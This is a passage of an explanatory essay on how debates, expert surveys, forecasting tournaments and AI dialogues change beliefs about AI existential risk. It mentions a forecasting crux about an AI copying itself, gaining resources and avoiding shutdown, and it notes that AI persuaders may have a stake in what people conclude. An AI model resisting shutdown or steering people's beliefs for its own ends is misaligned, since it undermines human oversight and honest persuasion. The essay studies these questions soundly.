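Random switching at that rate is quite plausible. Someone who thinks the risk is about 5% may not know whether that counts as "an existential threat", and could easily answer yes in the concert hall and no by email the next day. Because twice as many people had voted yes as no, random switching would move more people from yes to no than from no to yes.

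In the last row, 19% of yes voters and 7% of no voters ignore the second ballot. People may be more likely to answer an email if they have changed their minds or think their side has won. Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people in Toronto answered, or which side they were on. Even if a random sample of 500 audience members had answered, the margin of error would have been about four points, more than the official swing.

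Munk Debates (2023) nevertheless announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. That was the net swing; if the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched. One commenter on von Wendt's post similarly inferred that the audience largely hadn't changed their minds, even though 92% had said they could, but the net swing can't establish that.

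The only other evidence of the audience's views is a show of hands during the event. Von Wendt counted hands among the people seated behind the stage, who are visible in the video, and found nearly a tie. The moderator also seemed unable to see a clear majority. Support for the motion may therefore have fallen by much more than three points, though the people behind the stage were only a small part of the audience. None of these results suggests that Bengio and Tegmark won many people over on balance.

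### What the speakers were disagreeing about

Von Wendt thought the yes side had far better arguments and looked for other reasons it had not won easily. He suggested that Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun seem like the reasonable person in the middle. He also thought newcomers would find "people have always been afraid of technology" easier to follow than an explanation of why an AI system might seek power.

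A commenter on his post had almost the opposite impression of the debate. This viewer thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points and that Tegmark mostly attacked straw men, but still moved towards Bengio because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the viewer already knew and agreed with. That is a reasonable way to respond to a debate, and it means the side with the better arguments can still lose ground among well-informed listeners.

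The disagreement between LeCun and Mitchell also damages their case less than it seems to, because either view would be enough to defeat the motion. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* includes a comment pointing out that Mitchell's main argument, that uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, directly contradicted LeCun. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 40% chance that Mitchell is right and, if she is wrong, a 50% chance that LeCun is right about control. That listener should put the chance of no threat at 70%, higher than either argument would justify alone. The remaining 30% is still an alarming risk, so the same listener could sensibly vote yes.

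Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the yes side, thought the speakers were often talking past each other. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compared these positions to those of an outside observer, who can say that fires rarely spread through cities, and a fire chief, who has to treat that possibility as extremely serious. Two listeners who thought catastrophe equally likely could vote differently depending on which perspective they took.

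Byrnes also complained that the speakers kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, although the motion had no deadline. An asteroid due to hit Earth in 2123 would be an existential threat today. The speakers also argued about regulation and whether extinction deserved attention at all, which are questions separate from the motion. Byrnes thought both sides were making real arguments but phrasing them to convey which kind of person the audience should trust. He considered this effective for winning a debate but bad for finding the truth.

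A mistake in von Wendt's summary shows how hard a live exchange can be to follow. He first wrote that Bengio gave a 10–50% probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Von Wendt made this mistake even though he knew the subject well and had the video to check. People who heard the number once in a concert hall could easily have made it too, and some may have voted based on it.

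### Two predictions, three years later

LeCun predicted that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, would soon be obsolete, a prediction that one commenter on von Wendt's post called audacious. That has not happened. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) reviewed the progress of AI in October 2026 and was still comparing generations of the GPT series, up to GPT-6. "Soon" has no exact meaning, but anyone who expected a replacement within three years was wrong.

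On the other side, Bengio forecast that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, between 2028 and 2043, so the forecast cannot be proved wrong until 2043. The shorter-term expectation behind it is easier to check. Bengio and Tegmark expected rapid further progress because language models had succeeded, and the models have kept improving quickly.

These outcomes favour the yes side on capabilities but have limited bearing on the motion. LeCun already accepted that human-level AI might arrive within 20 years, and he expected it to come from a different method. His main reason for voting no was that people would keep such systems under control, and better language models do not by themselves refute that prediction.

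### How sides win other debates

One debate can't show which tactics work, but Zhang and colleagues (2016) analysed 108 debates in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*. The debates came from Intelligence Squared, an American series whose audience also votes twice. The researchers identified the ideas each side stressed in its opening statements by looking for words that one side used much more than the other. They then tracked how often each side returned to its own ideas during the discussion and how often it took up its opponents' ideas.

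Winners tended to spend the discussion taking up their opponents' points, while losers were more likely to keep promoting their own. This fits a commenter's complaint about the Munk debate. Mitchell said that a superintelligent system would understand people's real goals, and the commenter thought the yes side should have answered that it might understand them and still not care. Von Wendt similarly concluded that speakers need to address familiar objections directly and not rely on the logic of their own case.

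But Zhang and colleagues found only a correlation, so discussing the other side's points may not cause a team to win. A team whose opponents have made weak claims has more reason to discuss those claims, and might have won anyway.

Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate the strength of arguments from the debaters' style. Their model correctly predicted the winner in 74% of 118 debates when it used both content and style, and in 66% when it used only features of the language, a difference of about nine debates. They concluded that winning sides use stronger arguments.

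But their model could not check whether an argument was sound. It estimated the strength of arguments from the debates, partly by learning which ones were associated with winning. "Strong" therefore means persuasive to these audiences, even if the argument is false. The winner is also defined as the side that gained votes, so the handicap on the more popular side affects the results that both research teams were trying to explain.

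Debates can also change what the speakers believe. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) surveyed experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to defend and became more confident in that side's position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it remained after they had heard the other side for an hour, and paying them ten times as much for accurate answers did not remove it.

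People can come to believe a position simply because they have to defend it, so a speaker's sincerity is weak evidence that the position is true. The study also gives a reason to expect that speakers who have prepared for weeks to defend a side will concede little on stage, even when they hear a good objection. It doesn't imply that the debate created the Munk speakers' convictions, since they chose their own sides and already held their views.

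### One speaker against a rotating audience

A yes-or-no motion makes it hard to see which part of the case a listener rejects. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show called Doom Debates, used a different format at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, on 6 June 2026. He borrowed it from "Surrounded", a video series in which one person debates a circle of opponents. Shapira (2026) split his case into three claims and defended each for about 15 minutes:

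1. Godlike artificial superintelligence is coming soon.
2. People won't align the first such systems.
3. Even if they do, the resulting balance of power will be lethal.

Anyone in the audience could come up and challenge the current claim. When about half the audience raised flags, the next challenger took over. There were ten turns.

Splitting the case made some disagreements much more precise. On the third claim, Shapira argued that many rival groups with obedient superintelligences would end up in something like an unstable nuclear arms race. One challenger, William, answered that the first aligned system would probably have at least a month's lead and could use it to stop dangerous rivals. Shapira agreed that this would turn out well if it happened. By the end, they were arguing about whether one developer would gain a large enough lead. When another challenger, Marius, asked whether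 that was the most likely outcome, Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.

Marius also objected that Shapira was defending a three-step chain and should not get to assume in the third step that several groups would control superintelligences. Shapira replied that the second step was enough on its own, and that the third was for people who thought he was wrong about the second.

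The structure he described is not a simple chain. Suppose a listener gives the first claim a probability of 80%, the second 60%, and the third 50% if people do manage to align the systems. Assuming, as Shapira does, that unaligned superintelligence would cause extinction, the total is

0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 64%.

Multiplying the three claims as if they were linked premises would give only 24%. If a challenger completely refuted the third claim, the correct total would fall to 48%, but a listener using the weakest-link rule would reject the whole case. Marius was still right that the third claim contains an assumption of its own. If the listener thinks the danger in the third claim arises only when several groups control superintelligences, and gives that only a 50% chance, the third claim's probability falls from 50% to 25% and the total falls to 56%.

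The shorter claims did not prevent confusion over the word "soon". The first challenger doubted that superintelligence would arrive before 2032, and Shapira said that 2032 still counted as soon. He later told someone else that even 2050 would be "pretty soon", so a challenger could accept his claim without expecting anything remarkable for two decades.

The flags sometimes ended an exchange just as it reached an important point. Ishan, a challenger, said he saw no good evidence that AI systems would tend towards killing humanity, and asked why anyone should expect it. Shapira had just begun to explain what kind of evidence he could offer when the flags went up. The audience may have been bored, disliked his answer, or wanted to hear someone new. Shapira told challengers not to take the flags personally.

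Nobody took a vote before or after the session, which avoided false precision about who won but left no evidence that anyone changed their mind. Shapira had an advantage because he debates these questions for a living and recognised some objections from earlier shows, while his challengers had a few minutes each. Rotating challengers still exposed him to a range of objections that two opponents might not have raised.

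### Should Pinker have accepted a debate?

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, who ran the 2016 essay experiment, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI risk. He complained that Pinker had called people like him paranoid, and said Pinker should defend that view against someone who would push back. Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift*, gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000.

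Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argued that they reduce complex issues to two options, reward clever put-downs, turn the discussion into a struggle for dominance, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which he won, and recalled that an opponent opened it by calling his hair effeminate. He added that any bet between them should be on checkable predictions, not on how many people they could persuade.

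The Munk debate on AI used a yes-or-no ballot, and its audience began two to one in favour of the motion. That kind of ballot would hide much of what Pinker and Alexander agree on. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Alexander puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%. Pinker thinks people exaggerate that danger, but takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously.

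Alexander agreed that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on stage.

He then did much the same in writing. In 2022, critics pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added one. Alexander predicted that later models would overcome such failures, and says that Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023, Pinker doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially", and Alexander compared this with a chart of its progress since then. According to the Chinese article, Pinker had already conceded in his letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

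Writing has clear advantages for this purpose. Alexander had ten days to find statements going back to 2019, and readers can look up the originals. On a stage, Pinker would have had to respond from memory. But the written exchange still had faults that Pinker complained about. Alexander wrote that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm, chose which old statements to quote, and published his reply to an audience that mostly follows him already.

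A defender of live debate can reply that an opponent on stage can repeat the hardest question, which a writer may ignore. Marius did this to Shapira, who then admitted to an uncertainty that he could have left out of an essay. Many listeners would also never read a long exchange of letters, so their realistic alternative to a debate may be a talk with no opponent. The questioning at the Harvard event offered some of the same benefit without a declared winner.

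This reply is a fairly convincing defence of arguing in person, but it does not justify the vote. Most of Pinker's complaints are about features that organisers could change. They could divide the case into separate claims, as Shapira did, give the speakers more time, and ask the audience for probabilities. His suggestion of betting on predictions helps with some of those claims, such as how capable the next AI systems will be, but not with extinction.

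Organisers could also test whether a debate improves judgement by asking the audience, before and after it, to forecast whether specific events will happen within a year, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. They could then score the forecasts against what happened, commonly by squared error. Someone who moves from 50% to 70% on an event that later happens cuts their error from 0.25 to 0.09, while someone who moves to 30% raises it to 0.49. Comparing the audience with a group that spent the evening reading the same arguments could show whether the debate itself made people more accurate or only more certain.

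## How experts respond to the arguments, in surveys and in long exchanges

People at a debate hear each argument once, while AI researchers and professional forecasters can study it for months. AI researchers who know the vocabulary of AI safety tend to worry more about catastrophe, but this doesn't show that learning the arguments made them worry. In two long exchanges, worried experts and sceptical forecasters explained their reasons to each other but disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start. Researchers have several explanations for this but little evidence to choose between them.

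### Early interviews and a test of readings

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking for their reactions. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a lot for one conversation, but the figure doesn't show how much their beliefs changed or in which direction.

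Gates also ran a small pilot with Collin Burns to find out which introductory AI safety readings such researchers liked and agreed with. The 28 participants, picked at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences, preferred technical readings written for people in their field to more philosophical ones. In the discussion under *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, one reader doubted that many participants had spent the hour or more needed to read Carlsmith's report, and hoped someone would find or write material that both persuaded these researchers and directly conveyed the most pressing concerns about alignment. A reading can be popular because it avoids the claims its audience finds hardest to accept, so these ratings are a poor guide to which readings change minds.

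### Field's survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews, then rewrote the nine most popular as questionnaire statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, while most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

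The table shows the answers to seven of the statements. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
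| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

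Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool that people can switch off, and warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, and researchers should take the danger seriously.

The beliefs are correlated, but more loosely than this suggests. Field looked at correlations between statements and highlighted the five statements with the strongest ones, but did not sort respondents into groups. Many people held a mixture of the two views. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

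Safety researchers also differed from the other respondents much more on some statements than on others. They were only slightly more inclined to expect AI systems to have self-preservation drives, which are supposed to be central to the "agent" view. They disagreed far more strongly with the claim that people can always turn off a badly behaved system.

Field also asked how well people knew some AI safety terms. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had at most heard of it.

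People who knew such terms were less likely to hold "tool" beliefs. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew instrumental convergence were less likely to think that future AIs will be mere tools (29% compared with 41%), but that gap could easily be due to chance. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in those ratings.

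### Familiarity and concern

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity. Someone who already worries about AI has a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary, while someone who finds the first article unconvincing may stop reading and never come across terms like "scalable oversight".

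A person's job can also produce both the knowledge and the concern. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which implies that only seven of them rated the statements. None of the seven could have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because a single 4 would have pushed their average above 1.29. Suppose all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", as did 23% of all 111 respondents, or about 26 people. Four of those 26 agreed with the statement, so without the safety researchers the share is four out of 19, or 21%. Among people who didn't know the term, 41% agreed, and chance alone would produce a gap like this about 10% of the time.

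Respondents may also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting them. People often don't know specialist terms from their own field, and 41% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a well-established tool in machine learning.

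Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. A sceptic could use this in the same way, to argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, but neither correlation is good evidence of a cause.

A short experiment within the survey is a better test. Field randomly assigned people to read one of four passages and asked them to rate the statements before and after reading it. Three passages warned about the dangers of technology: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy on technology in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth was a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the Wired article did.

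Like the self-described experts at the Harvard talk, these experts barely changed their views. Only 87 got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Some of their objections were about the method of argument and had little to do with missing knowledge. One reader complained that anyone with a "scientific brain" knows not to extrapolate from a trend in a graph.

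### The persuasion tournament

Field's passages took less than five minutes to read, while the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, and the tournament covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes teams competing for cash prizes and a plan to reach consensus by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that people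 who debate policy rely on forecasts they rarely state. His more modest aim was to get both groups' beliefs written down, even if both turned out to be wrong.

AI experts and superforecasters did not reach a consensus on AI, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, including 3% for extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about the other extinction risks, but the difference was much larger for AI.

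Critics soon suggested that the exchange was too shallow to test anyone's arguments. One participant said that discussion within teams had dwindled. Another said they had noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted being unprepared to explain why AI deserved more attention. Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the case for AI risk in a couple of months while working on many other questions.

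### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, before most of these criticisms appeared, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive follow-up. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

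The researchers invited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The researchers also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this group, and others came from a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

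Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended three sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

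Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
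| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics' mean moved away from the concerned group's. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. If everyone had decided that the other side was as likely to be right as their own, and had taken the geometric mean of the two groups' odds, both groups would have ended near 1.8%.

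Much of the small convergence had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

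Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, they gave similar lists. Both lists included the sceptics' points that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. They also included the concerned group's points that nobody knows how to align powerful AI and that competition makes developers careless.

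A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. This is the survival chain that Soares used against Carlsmith. The summary did include the sceptics' own version, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The sceptics may have understood the individual reasons for concern but missed why the concerned group didn't start from a low probability of extinction.

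These results also count against Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity. The sceptics spent about two working weeks on the subject, could explain the main arguments for concern, and still gave a median estimate of 0.12%. But most of them were forecasters, and machine-learning researchers might respond differently to the same reading.

### Looking for questions that would change their minds

The project's main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about whether some event would happen by 2030, and the researchers collected forecasts on the most promising.

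A good crux needs an uncertain answer that matters. Suppose Alice gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will try to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The two possible changes have to balance:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

Alice's possible future estimates of the risk, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, should average to her current estimate. Otherwise, she would already expect to change her mind in a particular direction and should do so now. For the same reason, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above.

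The table gives median answers for some of the questions that mattered most to at least one group.

| Event by 2030 | Its chance, concerned | Its chance, sceptics | AI catastrophe if it happens, concerned | AI catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
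| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Experts expect weapons or technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find the abilities listed in the first row. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

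A positive result would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. This would barely change the gap in percentage points, but it would reduce the gap in odds from about 300-fold to about 33-fold. The effect contributes little to the average because the sceptics thought a positive result very unlikely.

Commonly debated topics mattered less. Learning whether AI would speed up American economic growth, write popular apps by itself or face compulsory government testing would not have moved the median person in either group. The researchers did not ask how people would respond if several surprising events happened together, which might move them much more than any single event.

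Each group also said it would be strongly influenced if its own experts changed their minds. This can be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes sides has probably learned something. But if all the members wait for others to change their minds first, a good argument could take a long time to change the group's view.

### Different starting points

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, the sceptics with 90% confidence and the concerned group with 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived on their continents.

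Timing explains part of the disagreement. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, so the groups may have been worried about different things.

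*Why They Disagree* sorts disputes about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and the disagreements the institute found were mainly causal. The researchers had fixed the definition of catastrophe, and both sides expected powerful AI. Many sceptics also thought the risk was worryingly high even by their own low estimates, so they did not lack moral concern. The two sides still disagreed about whether AI systems would develop lethal goals, whether they could kill everyone, and whether society would respond in time.

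People who start with different estimates can continue to disagree even if they reason perfectly. If both sides agree on the likelihood ratio of every new piece of evidence, each multiplies its odds by the same number, and a 330-fold gap remains 330-fold. This does not explain why each side gave so little weight to the fact that capable, well-informed people had started with a different estimate.

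### Different standards of evidence

The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. This fits their answers about METR, since a test result could shift the views of sceptics whom the theory had not persuaded.

Commenters on the institute's summary disagreed about whether this is a general difference in how the groups think. One said it might be special pleading unless the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. Another thought it came from the positions themselves, because sceptics can point out that nobody has ever built AGI or a technology certain to kill everyone, while people who expect a break with the past have to explain why it will happen.

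A third commenter accepted this explanation but denied that it helped the concerned side. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, the commenter argued, and one that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably not an exception. This is a serious point, but those forecasting records come mostly from questions that resolve within two years. Nobody knows how well the same people judge events several decades away.

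### Distrust, selection and late answers

There are signs of distrust between the groups, but not enough to explain the gap. Most participants were satisfied with the other side and still didn't change their minds. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one of the 11 sceptics was dissatisfied with the concerned group. One sceptic thought the concerned group spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". The commenter who doubted long arguments also suspected people working on AI safety of bias, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

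How the researchers chose participants probably made convergence less likely. They wanted people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. They were not looking for people who find both sides partly convincing, who would tend to give estimates between 1% and 10%.

Karger and colleagues emphasise the lack of feedback on long-range forecasts. They argue that the tournament's outcome would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed. A forecaster who is wrong about next year may soon be embarrassed, but nobody will score a forecast about 2100 for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how high other people's long-range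 forecasts would be.

The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should expect little harm soon and great harm later. The overestimates are stronger evidence, since they suggest that worried participants didn't realise how unusual their views were, perhaps because they mostly talked to people who shared them.

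Such stubbornness also appears in disputes outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents in such disputes. Asked whether the project had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some said they had learned when each side's theory holds. The two groups of forecasters likewise learned more about where they disagreed, but still did not agree on the risk.

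### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
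| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each question, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The fair ratio is much lower, because all four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in AI and multiplying counts much of the same evidence repeatedly.

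The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, though the experts overestimated progress on green technology by more. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of existential risk.

The AI results should still affect the sceptics' estimates somewhat. One reason they gave for their low estimates was that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone, and faster progress weakens that reason. It affects their other reasons much less, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or people's ability to keep AI under control.

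Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, it will be further evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better.

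## Conversation with an AI system, and debate between AI systems

The worried experts and sceptical forecasters talked for weeks and hardly changed each other's minds. In experiments on other subjects, a few minutes of text conversation with an AI system changed people's views considerably, even about conspiracy theories they firmly believed. But false claims seemed to persuade them about as well as true ones. People judged factual claims more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue opposite sides than after hearing one that might be wrong. These results may not apply to AI risk, where nobody knows the right answers and the AI system may have a stake in what people conclude.

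### Answering the listener's own objection

A writer has to guess which objections readers have. Someone who thinks people would switch off a dangerous AI learns little from an article about how fast AI is improving. In a conversation, the listener can raise that doubt and get an answer. Such an answer is like a refutational message, except that it addresses an objection the listener actually holds.

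A good answer from a skilled speaker can be weak evidence. Suppose a listener has a credence of 10% in a claim, and a chatbot convincingly answers their main objection. If the chatbot could do this 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and the listener's credence should rise only to 11%. A friend who is less skilled at arguing might give a convincing answer 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A convincing answer from the friend would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise the credence to 25%. A listener who can check the reasoning doesn't need this calculation, but few people can check everything in a long reply.

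### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of an AI dialogue change people's minds. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. An AI model summarised each belief in one statement. Participants rated their confidence in that statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI system that argued against it. The analysis covered people who started at 50 or above, with an average of about 81.

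The first experiment used GPT-4 and changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. The second used GPT-5.2 and tested whether people needed a dialogue at all.

| Experiment | What people received | People | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| 1 | Warning that the AI would try to change their mind | 132 | 9.1 |
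| 1 | Dialogue presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 137 | 13.8 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without facts or counterarguments | 129 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| 2 | One message answering their stated reasons | 364 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

The effect was about two-thirds smaller when the AI argued without facts and counterarguments. It still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11.

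None of the other changes in the first experiment made a detectable difference. But each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard dialogue's effect. Announcing the aim to persuade could therefore have reduced that effect by a third without the researchers noticing.

Demand effects probably don't explain the result. People who knew the AI was meant to change their minds could most easily guess the desired answer, yet their views changed slightly less than those of the standard group. An earlier study by the same researchers also found that the effect lasted two months.

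The single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, so most of the benefit did not require a back-and-forth. But the AI tailored that message to the person's own reasons, and no group read a standard article about their theory, so the experiments don't show how much the tailoring contributed.

People who said they had often heard arguments against their theory changed their minds about as much as everyone else. This differs from the Harvard talk, where newcomers changed their views most. Perhaps the AI found arguments that were new even to people who had heard many, whereas a talk gives everyone the same ones.

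Conspiracy theories suit this method unusually well because so many facts contradict them. When someone says that the flag in the Apollo photographs should have hung limp, an AI system can explain that a horizontal rod held it out. An argument about a future AI catastrophe has to rely more on reasoning. Costello and colleagues removed facts and reasoned counterarguments at the same time, so their results don't show how persuasive reasoning would be with few facts to support it.

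### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

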